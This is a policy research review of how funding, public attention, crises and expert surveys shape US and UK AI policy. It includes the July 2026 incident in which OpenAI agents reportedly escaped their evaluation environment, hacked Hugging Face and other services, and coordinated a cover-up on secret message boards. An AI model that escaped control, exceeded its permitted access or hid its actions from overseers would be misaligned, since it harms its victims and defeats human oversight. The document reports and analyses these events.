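The Center for AI Policy's closure and ARI's growth are evidence that funding helps determine which organisations survive and grow, but not that either group changed its message to please a donor. Funders' choices of which groups to support can change what officials hear even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if a foundation supports the two groups out of ten that already worry most about bioweapons, officials will hear more about bioweapons.

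There is some evidence that funders influence their grantees more directly. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants "may bend over backwards" to follow even a grantmaker's casual suggestions. Hazell's advice changed what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did, though the institute had already been considering a fellowship. According to Medvetz, the policy experts who switched to the subject of terrorism after 2001 were also following their funders.

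Open Philanthropy has replied to such suspicions by pointing out that its grantees often disagree with it and with each other, and that several regularly criticise the leading AI companies. This is evidence against a strict party line, but it doesn't rule out self-censorship, because if a group softens a report before anyone else sees it, outsiders have no earlier draft to compare with the published version.

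It can be hard to tell why an organisation has changed its message. In its campaign against Trahan, ARI, which is known for AI safety, ran advertisements about civil rights and school shootings. Its donors may have wanted this, but Leicht attributes the choice to ARI's need to keep its allies together. ARI may also have judged that voters care more about schools than about advanced AI.

Changes in funders' priorities offer a better test. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, has stopped funding some areas that Coefficient used to support. A researcher could compare what the affected groups published before and after losing this money. If they moved to subjects that Good Ventures still funds, the money was changing what they said. If they kept to their old subjects and shrank or closed, the money had mostly determined which groups had the means to speak.

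## Does media or public attention change what policymakers say and do about AI?

Members of the US Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did, but there is much less evidence that public or media attention changes their opinions or the laws they pass.

Policymakers can respond to media or public attention by mentioning AI, becoming concerned about it, backing a bill or passing a law. They often take one of these steps without taking the next. For example, a senator may tweet about deepfakes only because they are in the news, or may worry about them but never draft a bill. Researchers know most about mentions because they are public, dated and easy to count.

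### Tweets about AI, 2017–2019

For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He found Twitter accounts for 639 of the 645 people who served in Congress during those years, but only 291 of them tweeted about AI.

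Schiff used lists of keywords to identify three frames in messages: ethics (words such as "bias" and "privacy"), innovation ("growth" and "invest"), and competition with other countries ("China" and "arms race"). A message could have more than one frame. He checked the lists against 2,000 tweets that he had sorted by hand, and the F1 scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.96.

The ethics list also included "threat", "humanity" and words beginning with "safe", so a warning of extinction and a complaint about biased hiring software could both count as ethics. Schiff's results therefore can't show whether Congress responds differently to catastrophic risks than to present harms.

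### How a vector autoregression works

Schiff mainly uses vector autoregression to study influence in several directions at once. This method can be used to test whether last week's public attention helps to predict this week's attention from policymakers, after accounting for policymakers' own past attention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that legislators make four statements about AI in a normal week and the public writes 10,000 posts. After studying a few years of weekly counts, a researcher finds that this equation fits best:

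statements this week = 1 + 0.5 × statements last week + 0.1 × thousands of posts last week

In a normal week, the equation gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Then the number of posts triples for a single week.

| Week | Public posts (thousands) | Legislators' statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 |

For week 3, the equation predicts 1 + (0.5 × 4) + (0.1 × 30) = 6 statements. Someone who knew only how many statements legislators had made before would have expected four again, so knowing about the posts improves the prediction. Statements stay above normal in weeks 4 and 5 because legislators keep talking about a subject they have just taken up. The equation accounts for this by including their past statements. Otherwise, the researcher might attribute to the public statements that legislators would have made anyway. A second equation predicts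 public posts from the same two numbers, to check whether legislators are leading the public.

But a good prediction doesn't prove influence. Suppose no legislator ever looks at social media, and a company launches a popular chatbot in week 2. People post about it immediately, while legislators' offices need a week to write and approve two extra statements. The counts would match the table, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the public had influenced legislators.

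She could add product launches to the model as a third series, but this only works for causes she knows about and can measure. Schiff included *New York Times* coverage, which should account for some outside events. He thinks little else would bring AI to policymakers' attention. That seems doubtful, given how widely Chuck Schumer consulted before announcing his AI plans in 2023.

### What Schiff found

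Schiff also used a simpler model that compares counts within the same week. When public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a number usually varies, members of Congress together sent 1.49 more tweets about AI that week. Schiff reports this as 22.4% above their weekly average of 6.66, but his total of 1,477 tweets over 157 weeks implies an average of 9.4, which would make the increase about 16%.

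This table gives his estimates by frame:

| Subject of Congress's tweets | Change when the public tweeted more | P value | Change when the *New York Times* published more | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | 0.003 | +13.1% | 0.024 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 | +18.0% | 0.012 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 | +13.6% | 0.079 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 | +3.7% | 0.736 |

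Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI, because a similar rise in Congress's tweets went with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. But the statistical evidence was about equally strong in both directions, with P values of 0.003 and 0.002, and two series that rise and fall together in the same week will each appear to predict the other. The percentages probably differ mainly because Congress's small weekly count varies more, relative to its average, than the public's count of over 30,000.

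The evidence on timing is also inconclusive. When Schiff used only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The vector autoregression gives his conclusion more support. In that model, the public accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention and the *New York Times* for 4–5%, while Congress explained almost none of the variation in the public's. But these estimates depend partly on an assumption about whose attention changes first within a week, which can't be tested with weekly counts.

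One of his further checks is hard to interpret. Among the 306 members who tweeted most, he reports 6.23 extra tweets a week when the public tweeted more, but 1.10 for all of Congress by the same method. Both figures could be right only if the other members tweeted much less about AI in those weeks.

Schiff expected the public to have a special influence on ethics, because ordinary people experience faulty algorithms and surveillance directly. He found no sign of this, but he goes further and concludes that the public influences Congress only on AI in general and its economic side. His P values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4% to 36% for innovation and −5% to 31% for ethics. These overlap so much that the public could easily have had the same influence on both.

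The people who tweeted with #AI were also unrepresentative of the general public. They wrote about innovation nearly four times as often as about ethics, and Schiff notes that Twitter users tend to be younger, more educated and more urban than other Americans. He cites Barberá and colleagues (2019), who looked at 100 policy topics and found that Congress did not follow the general public's priorities, though more attentive groups had a modest influence. People who post about AI every week probably resemble these attentive groups more than they resemble the general public.

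The share of Congress's AI tweets that were about ethics rose from almost zero to about half over the three years, while the share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the public on Twitter must have driven most of the change in Congress. Briefings from AI policy organisations could have done so, but so, equally, could news coverage or a few members' personal interest.

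National politicians may also influence state legislators. *Bottom up top down*, which covers more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 on all kinds of issues, reports that state legislators consistently responded to debates among members of Congress as well as to the public in their own states. An organisation that gets a few members of Congress talking about an AI risk might therefore reach state legislators it has never contacted.

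Public debate about AI can grow without politicians taking up its warnings, as it did in Sweden. Academics wrote the largest share of the 74 opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues studied. Politicians wrote no more than 14, and only three of those were mainly about risk. Bruinsma and colleagues also cite research finding that Swedish voters in the 1980s and 1990s followed their parties' opinions on computers and robotics, rather than the other way round.

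### Why warnings of extinction did not mobilise the public

Public attention would put more pressure on politicians if people cared enough about AI to vote on it, protest or write to them. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that prominent warnings of extinction had not made people care that much by late 2025. In the polls they cite, a steady 60% or so of people were concerned about loss of control. But when they surveyed roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

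Internet searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low even after the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer two explanations besides people's reluctance to think about death. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Both are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from research on other subjects.

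In a message test, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least persuasive of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. However, messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did better than those about inequality or mental health. The poor result for existential risk may therefore be specific to extinction rather than common to all catastrophic risks.

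A test like this only ranks messages, so the one ranked last might still persuade many people. Choosing a message on a screen also takes far less effort than contacting a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups raise doubts about the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them to political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

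The public may have become more active since the research ended in October 2025. Colin McGlynn saw anger about data centres among voters in 2026, which may be a sign of this. If he was right, people mobilised over something more concrete than extinction, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. A poll would be better evidence than his impression if it asked people what they considered the country's most important problem and whether they had contacted a politician about AI. Asking only whether AI worries them would reveal little, because most people were already worried when few of them acted.

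Organisations can still influence policy when public interest is low. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that insiders mostly decide policy on issues the public ignores. This makes direct access to policymakers more valuable, and it may favour companies most.

### Experiments on legislators

A researcher can deal with hidden causes by choosing at random which legislators receive information. A product launch would then affect every group equally, so any difference between the groups would come from the information or from chance.

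For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, half of which stressed technological competition and half ethics. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, while others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank.

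The researchers recorded which legislators clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that legislators of both parties engaged as readily with ethical harm as with economic competition.

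This is encouraging for a small organisation, because it shows that an email can get a legislator's office to look at an unfamiliar subject. But the percentages are relative, so if 5% of the control group had responded, a 34% increase would mean fewer than two extra offices in every hundred. Some of the clicks may also have come from aides. Above all, Schiff and Schiff measured engagement with information about AI, not whether anyone's opinion changed, and a legislator might read about Robert Williams and still support police facial recognition.

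Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more. Offices in well-resourced legislatures also engaged more, so the legislators who most need outside information may be the hardest to reach. Schiff and Schiff ran their experiment a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators were likely to be getting many emails about AI. The same message would probably compete with more emails today.

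*How New Issues Become Polarized* reports on a survey that Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) sent to 7,355 legislators' offices in December 2021. Of these, 129 (about 2%) answered. The survey asked what they knew about AI, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and what rules they would support. It recorded opinions only once, so it can't show whether a briefing or a news story had changed them. The people who answered may also have been more interested in AI than those who didn't.

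Experiments on subjects other than AI give some idea of what influences politicians. In one, described by PoliSciData, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 Danish political candidates an invitation to read a report. About 27% opened it when the email highlighted statistics on a problem or public opinion, more than when it highlighted news stories or rival parties. In American state legislatures, a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced lawmakers more than a passionate advocate or a professional lobbyist did. An AI policy organisation might therefore do better to supply figures to a legislature's own researchers than to seek more media coverage.

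Researchers could test how legislators react to media stories about AI by adapting the design of Helfer and Van Aelst (2020), who gave Dutch and Swiss legislators controlled media reports and asked how they would respond. The reports could concern either biased software or loss of control of AI, and quote either a company or a civil-rights group. Researchers could ask each legislator, before and after reading, how serious the risk is. They would need to ask again months later, because any increase in concern may not last.

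### Bills and laws

Evidence on bills and laws comes mainly from case studies. US state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson and colleagues examined legislative debates over laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that the parties often cooperated because neither had yet claimed AI as its own issue. Legislators deferred to experts they regarded as nonpartisan, especially academics.

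The laws' supporters also chose which existing policy area to attach AI to, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, someone worried about biased algorithms could present them as an insurance pricing problem if a debate about criminal justice would divide the parties. This differs from venue shopping because the bill may stay in the same legislature. The choice of policy area determines which experts and lobbyists legislators expect to hear from, and therefore which aspects of the risk they consider.

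This is better evidence of influence on lawmaking than a count of tweets, because the researchers followed arguments through the debates. But they studied only laws that passed. If professors also testified for similar bills that failed, their support may not be why these laws passed. Legislators had also taken up the subject before the debates, so the cases show more about how AI bills succeed than about why anyone introduced them.

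Other conditions may matter more than attention to AI. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which unemployment and inflation explained states' adoption of AI legislation better than one-party control of government did. They also think cooperation became harder after 2022, as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from fairly uncontroversial measures to stricter rules. Advice that helped pass a law in 2021 might therefore fail now.

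### Following one risk from a report to a law

None of these studies follows a single risk from an organisation's report, through the news, to the text of a bill or law. A researcher doing this would need to choose the reports before knowing what became of them, because working backwards from enacted laws would miss the reports that legislators ignored.

For each report, a researcher would need the publication date, the news stories that drew on it, records of briefings and emails, and successive drafts of related bills. She would also need hearing transcripts and speeches from before and after publication. Distinctive wording would help show who influenced whom. For example, an institute might propose that developers must report the theft of an AI model within 72 hours, and a bill with the same deadline might appear four months later. If a draft of the bill from before the proposal said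 "promptly", the institute may have supplied the number, but if that draft already said 72 hours, the institute may have copied it from the legislators.

Comparing the wording of reports and laws would reveal influence on policymakers' choice of remedies more easily than influence on which problems they consider. A report could persuade a committee to investigate model theft without any of its wording appearing in the law. Interviews with aides could reveal some of this influence, though aides may forget where they first heard an idea or prefer to claim it as their own.

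Random assignment would still be the best way to establish cause. An institute that has time to brief only 100 of 200 interested offices could choose them by lottery, then compare the two groups' bills, votes and questions at hearings over the next two years. It could also publish some reports on random dates, as King and colleagues did with news articles, to see whether media coverage adds to the effect of the briefings. Researchers could start by checking whether the offices that received information in Schiff and Schiff's 2021 emails later sponsored more AI bills than the control group. One email probably wouldn't have a measurable effect on bills years later, but regular briefings might.

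## Do crises change which AI risks and advisers governments listen to?

Crises can change whom governments listen to, but so can other things. Governments' interest in AI safety rose in 2023, when people were reacting to a popular product and some alarming letters. It fell in 2025 without an accident to prompt the change. It rose again in 2026 following an accident, after which members of Congress sought out people whose warnings most members had ignored.

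### The letters of 2023 and Bletchley Park

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites a Pew poll in which 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its release in November 2022. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no major laboratory paused. Anyone could sign online, although *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) calls the signatories experts.

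On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

The British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have started the government's interest in advanced AI. But it may have influenced the subject of the summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in June and held at Bletchley Park in November.

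Besides ministers and AI companies, Sunak's government invited the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI to its 2023 AI Safety Summit. These three organisations rarely got to meet so many ministers at once. The government also invited a few organisations that work mostly on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no trade union.

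Days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter, organised by the Trades Union Congress and two digital-rights groups, that called the summit a "missed opportunity". They complained that a few large companies dominated it while the people AI was already affecting, such as workers who could be sacked by an algorithm, were marginalised. The summit did marginalise unions. Whether the rest of the guest list was unfair depends on whether the summit should have focused on the most advanced models, which was the underlying disagreement.

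Attention lasted until about the end of 2024. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, thinks the change from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 best illustrates its decline. In Paris, US vice president JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Some institutions survived, as Downs would have expected from his study of the environment. Britain and the United States both kept the AI institutes they had set up in 2023, but changed the institutes' names and some of their work.

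### The turn of 2025

The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Kraus contrasts it with their code of conduct from two years earlier, which covered testing models for biological threats. The main worries in the new statement were strain on power grids and missing out on the technology. NATO adopted a plan that described some procurement risks as "an inherent part of innovation", and Congress considered blocking most state laws on AI.

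The turn to security hurt people who work on present harms at least as much as those who warn of catastrophe. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The White House wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. Cyberattacks and biological weapons fitted the new emphasis on security but discriminatory software did not, and researchers who studied it probably lost useful contacts in both governments.

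Meanwhile, companies had some well-placed advocates. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs. In 2023 he warned that the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral".

Kraus attributes much of the turn to Donald Trump's return to office, but says it started earlier in France. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models, 18 months after proposing such rules itself. Kraus also mentions competition with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was profitable and useful.

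Something like a focusing event occurred in January 2025, though without an accident, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The release set off record losses in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, and an influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Trump administration mostly treated Chinese progress as a reason to go faster, though someone worried about loss of control could have treated R1 as evidence that dangerous abilities would spread quickly. People had also interpreted ChatGPT in opposite ways. It frightened many of those who signed the pause letter, while Google's managers declared a "code red" and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

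The warnings of 2023 may have contributed to the AI race. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who said AI would soon transform the world gave its makers free publicity and encouraged the White House to see it as vital to the nation's survival, though he says this is only part of the explanation. Officials were also hearing about AI's importance from companies and from people who wanted to beat China, so it is hard to know how much the warnings added.

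In late 2025 Bloomberg Law carried an essay on how AI "doomers" were losing the argument, but politicians' interest in AI risks began to recover before the accident of July 2026. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Trump was accepting some regulation by March 2026, and attributes this to public discontent ahead of the midterm elections. In May lawmakers were reacting to a model considered too dangerous to release, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. NOTUS reported that by June a Republican and a Democrat had introduced a House bill with national safety guidelines.

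### An attack and a resignation

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was running them. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

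OpenAI brought in outside investigators from METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. In late August they published a 91-page report. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, they found that about 1,200 agents had been involved and had used secret message boards to plan the attack and discuss how to cover it up. By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies.

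Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 21 July, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" that lets people shut down an AI system. The following week, about 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

The much larger surge came seven weeks after the disclosure. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had 159 million views two days later, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him, and one, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%.

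*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that week that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. One Republican wanted a special session on AI, and a Democratic senator proposed a bipartisan select committee.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that Coxon's warning was old. Hinton, who was far more eminent, had left Google in 2023 to say much the same. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks news of Coxon's resignation, which would once have gone unnoticed, spread quickly because the July attack and recent breakthroughs had already made people outside the industry uneasy.

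Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, gave a different explanation in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, saying that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. This is plausible, since few senators came to the 2023 forum on catastrophic risks that Bengio and Russell attended.

AI also became more salient to voters, by as much in one week as in the whole of the previous year, according to figures from the pollster David Shor quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Even after this rise, Shor put AI only 22nd out of 39 among voters' concerns, about level with crime. Yet 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. As in the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cited, many people could believe in the danger without treating it as a priority.

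### Who got the meetings

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Matt Stieb of *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Then, in September, he arranged to meet one representative in Washington and others kept joining them. "We must have had six members coming through frantically asking a bunch of questions," he said, as quoted by thezvi. They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do. Soares thought it was the first time they had asked.

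Soares is an advocate describing a single meeting, and he has reason to stress lawmakers' interest. But three of the five witnesses at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" a few weeks later shared his concerns: Chris Painter of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts how advanced AI might develop. The other two were experts on law and cybersecurity. No AI company testified, unlike at Blumenthal's earlier hearings, and unions and civil-rights groups were again absent.

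The senators were also paying more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that people may not understand. Many of their questions were about it. One senator asked whether Congress should simply ban it, according to a sympathetic observer whose account thezvi reprints.

Companies also used the moment to approach Congress. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, met Representative Jay Obernolte, who had a bipartisan AI bill before Congress. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* quotes Obernolte as saying that Lehane "was actually asking how he could be helpful". Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress until somebody leaked it. In *AI #191*, thezvi describes the draft as similar to, but weaker than, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI.

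It is less clear what happened to people who work on present harms. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and military AI. The linguist Emily Bender complained that reporters treated industry insiders as experts and put their critics in what she called the "sceptics box". Yet the AI bill that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to a vote in September was about data centres, which had angered voters for months. The Future of Life Institute also had Senator Bernie Sanders speak at its Washington assembly on 15 September, where he promoted a moratorium on new data centres and attacked the companies' race to superintelligence.

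Access to the facts depended on AI companies as well as lawmakers. In November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, judged by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as a trade secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR had this access only because the company allowed it. A government that relies on METR for independent advice therefore depends partly on Anthropic.

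### From attention to law

Congress left for its election recess without passing a law on advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. Members had little time, since the House met for only four more days after the week of Coxon's resignation. They also backed different measures. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, two other House members wanted voluntary standards for tracking AI agents, and Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on compulsory testing for nuclear and biological threats.

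The people with the most power to pass a law were also the least alarmed. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that Trump called AI's supposed risks to humanity a "hoax" and Johnson said AI companies should "self-police". Some Democrats had doubts too. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that people who made extreme predictions usually lost credibility, and that it would be "a waste" to have staff learn about AI if a select committee could do it for them. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argued instead for rebuilding the technical advice service that Congress lost in 1995.

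Investigators could act without waiting for new laws. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, the Federal Trade Commission examined OpenAI and Anthropic, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new AI task force in October, even though he still opposed a slowdown.

The November elections made a law more likely. 80,000 Hours reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

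80,000 Hours thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the vote against Republicans. It cites no poll for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Shor's ranking of AI as 22nd two months earlier. Concern may have grown in between, but 80,000 Hours wants Congress to act on AI, so it has an interest in reading the election as support for that. Voters who were angry about data centres also may not have been worried about extinction.

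### Was the response orchestrated?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claims that effective altruists planned the response in advance to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. It links the people involved through jobs, donors, online accounts, marriages and former relationships. For example, Encode AI, a non-profit that supported *Pacing the Frontier*, gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funded Redwood Research.

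The best evidence concerns Coxon, whose interview the *Wall Street Journal* published 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode's general counsel and Kokotajlo were among three people who reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon must have arranged the interview beforehand, and some campaigners probably knew the thread was coming. This fits badly with Lambert's description of him as "totally unaware" of what would follow, unless Lambert meant only its scale, since nobody could have planned on 159 million views.

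The rest of the evidence shows a small, well-funded community whose members know each other, but not that anyone directed the employees who signed the letter, the members of Congress who reposted Coxon's thread or the rival chief executives who later endorsed slowing down. The newspaper notes that Lieu and Obernolte received donations from Anthropic, but it also says that Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, so he had presumably been working on it before the attack. It links Steven Adler, who helps to lead another group behind the letter, to effective altruism through an old job and a political donation, but leaves out his roughly four years at OpenAI, which are a simpler explanation for his interest in AI safety. The same method would connect the Stanford Review to the technology investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded it, without showing that he had any say in the article.

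Campaigners also did not invent the incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. METR and Redwood belong to the network that the Stanford Review describes, so a sceptic might want evidence beyond their report. Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered an attack on RubyGems, which stores code used across the software industry. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in that attack too, though it called their actions "benign". The Stanford Review calls the Hugging Face attack "standalone", but that is hard to maintain after these disclosures.

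Others suspected the companies' motives. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking a cartel. Its grounds are that he called for slower development four days after Coxon's resignation and that smaller rivals might not be able to afford the rules he wanted. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. thezvi replies that companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if they wanted to promote the idea. Still, a company could dislike unplanned warnings and later find them useful.

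The critics also had organised support. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and concluded that much of the backlash came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political committees and the White House. Johnston runs a group that monitors AI companies, and he accepts that safety organisations are also well funded. His study has a similar weakness to the Stanford Review's. He searched for accounts making these arguments and then looked for their connections, so he can't say how much of the criticism would have appeared without those connections. He also found prominent critics with no known ties to the industry.

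### Did events or organisations make the difference?

Soares's experience is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. In September 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about the danger of superintelligent AI. A review of the year since publication, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), reports that a congressman held the book up in the Capitol the following January. Soares still had to seek out lawmakers then, but by September 2026 members of Congress were coming to him. His message and employer had not changed, so events must explain most of the difference.

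The earlier work probably affected who was ready to respond. thezvi reports that reading the book had convinced Casar of the extinction risk before the attack and Coxon's resignation led people to listen to his proposed ban.

Organisations had more influence over what people thought the attack meant. People could have seen it as a failure of computer security, or as damage that a company should answer for under existing law, as Wimbish and Dayen would prefer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Coxon called it a "warning shot" and connected it to superintelligence. Their interpretation dominated September's debate in Congress, although the subpoena and the trade commission's inquiry show that officials also took the question of legal responsibility seriously.

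An accident may also need a person to draw attention to it before politicians respond strongly. Congress reacted less to METR and Redwood's alarming report than to the resignation of Coxon, an unknown researcher whose post came seven weeks after the disclosure. This is only one case, though, and the other disclosures that summer may have had a cumulative effect.

In 2025, people who wanted to compete with China had a persuasive interpretation of events and sympathetic listeners in power. Safety organisations had the more persuasive interpretation in 2026, but they lacked support from the president and the House, so they gained meetings and hearings much faster than laws.

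Whittlestone and 80,000 Hours advise safety advocates to draft policies now for use after the next incident, which is how Kingdon would expect them to use a policy window. 80,000 Hours warns that legislators who know much less about AI would then get involved, and that the public would want a simple demand such as "ban superintelligence". Companies can prepare drafts too, as Anthropic did. A law written in advance also may not fit the accident that occurs. California already required AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, but the rule did not cover the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI's agents had escaped during an evaluation.

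## Do the risks on government agendas match those that experts rank highest?

Government agendas only partly match expert rankings. Experts surveyed by MIT put AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power among the most severe AI risks. US federal documents mention AI-enabled weapons fairly often but hardly mention the concentration of power. A mismatch like this shows that an agenda is distorted only if expert opinion is the right standard for judging it, and there are several other possible standards.

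### What 272 experts told MIT

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 groups of risks in Slattery and colleagues' repository. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed every round.

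For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an event such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. The five risks rated most severe had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little.

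The probabilities are hard to interpret because the kinds of catastrophe aren't equally bad. US agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by that measure a $100 billion loss is no worse than 10,000 deaths. An expert who expected an expensive cyberattack and one who expected an engineered pandemic could both have chosen "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

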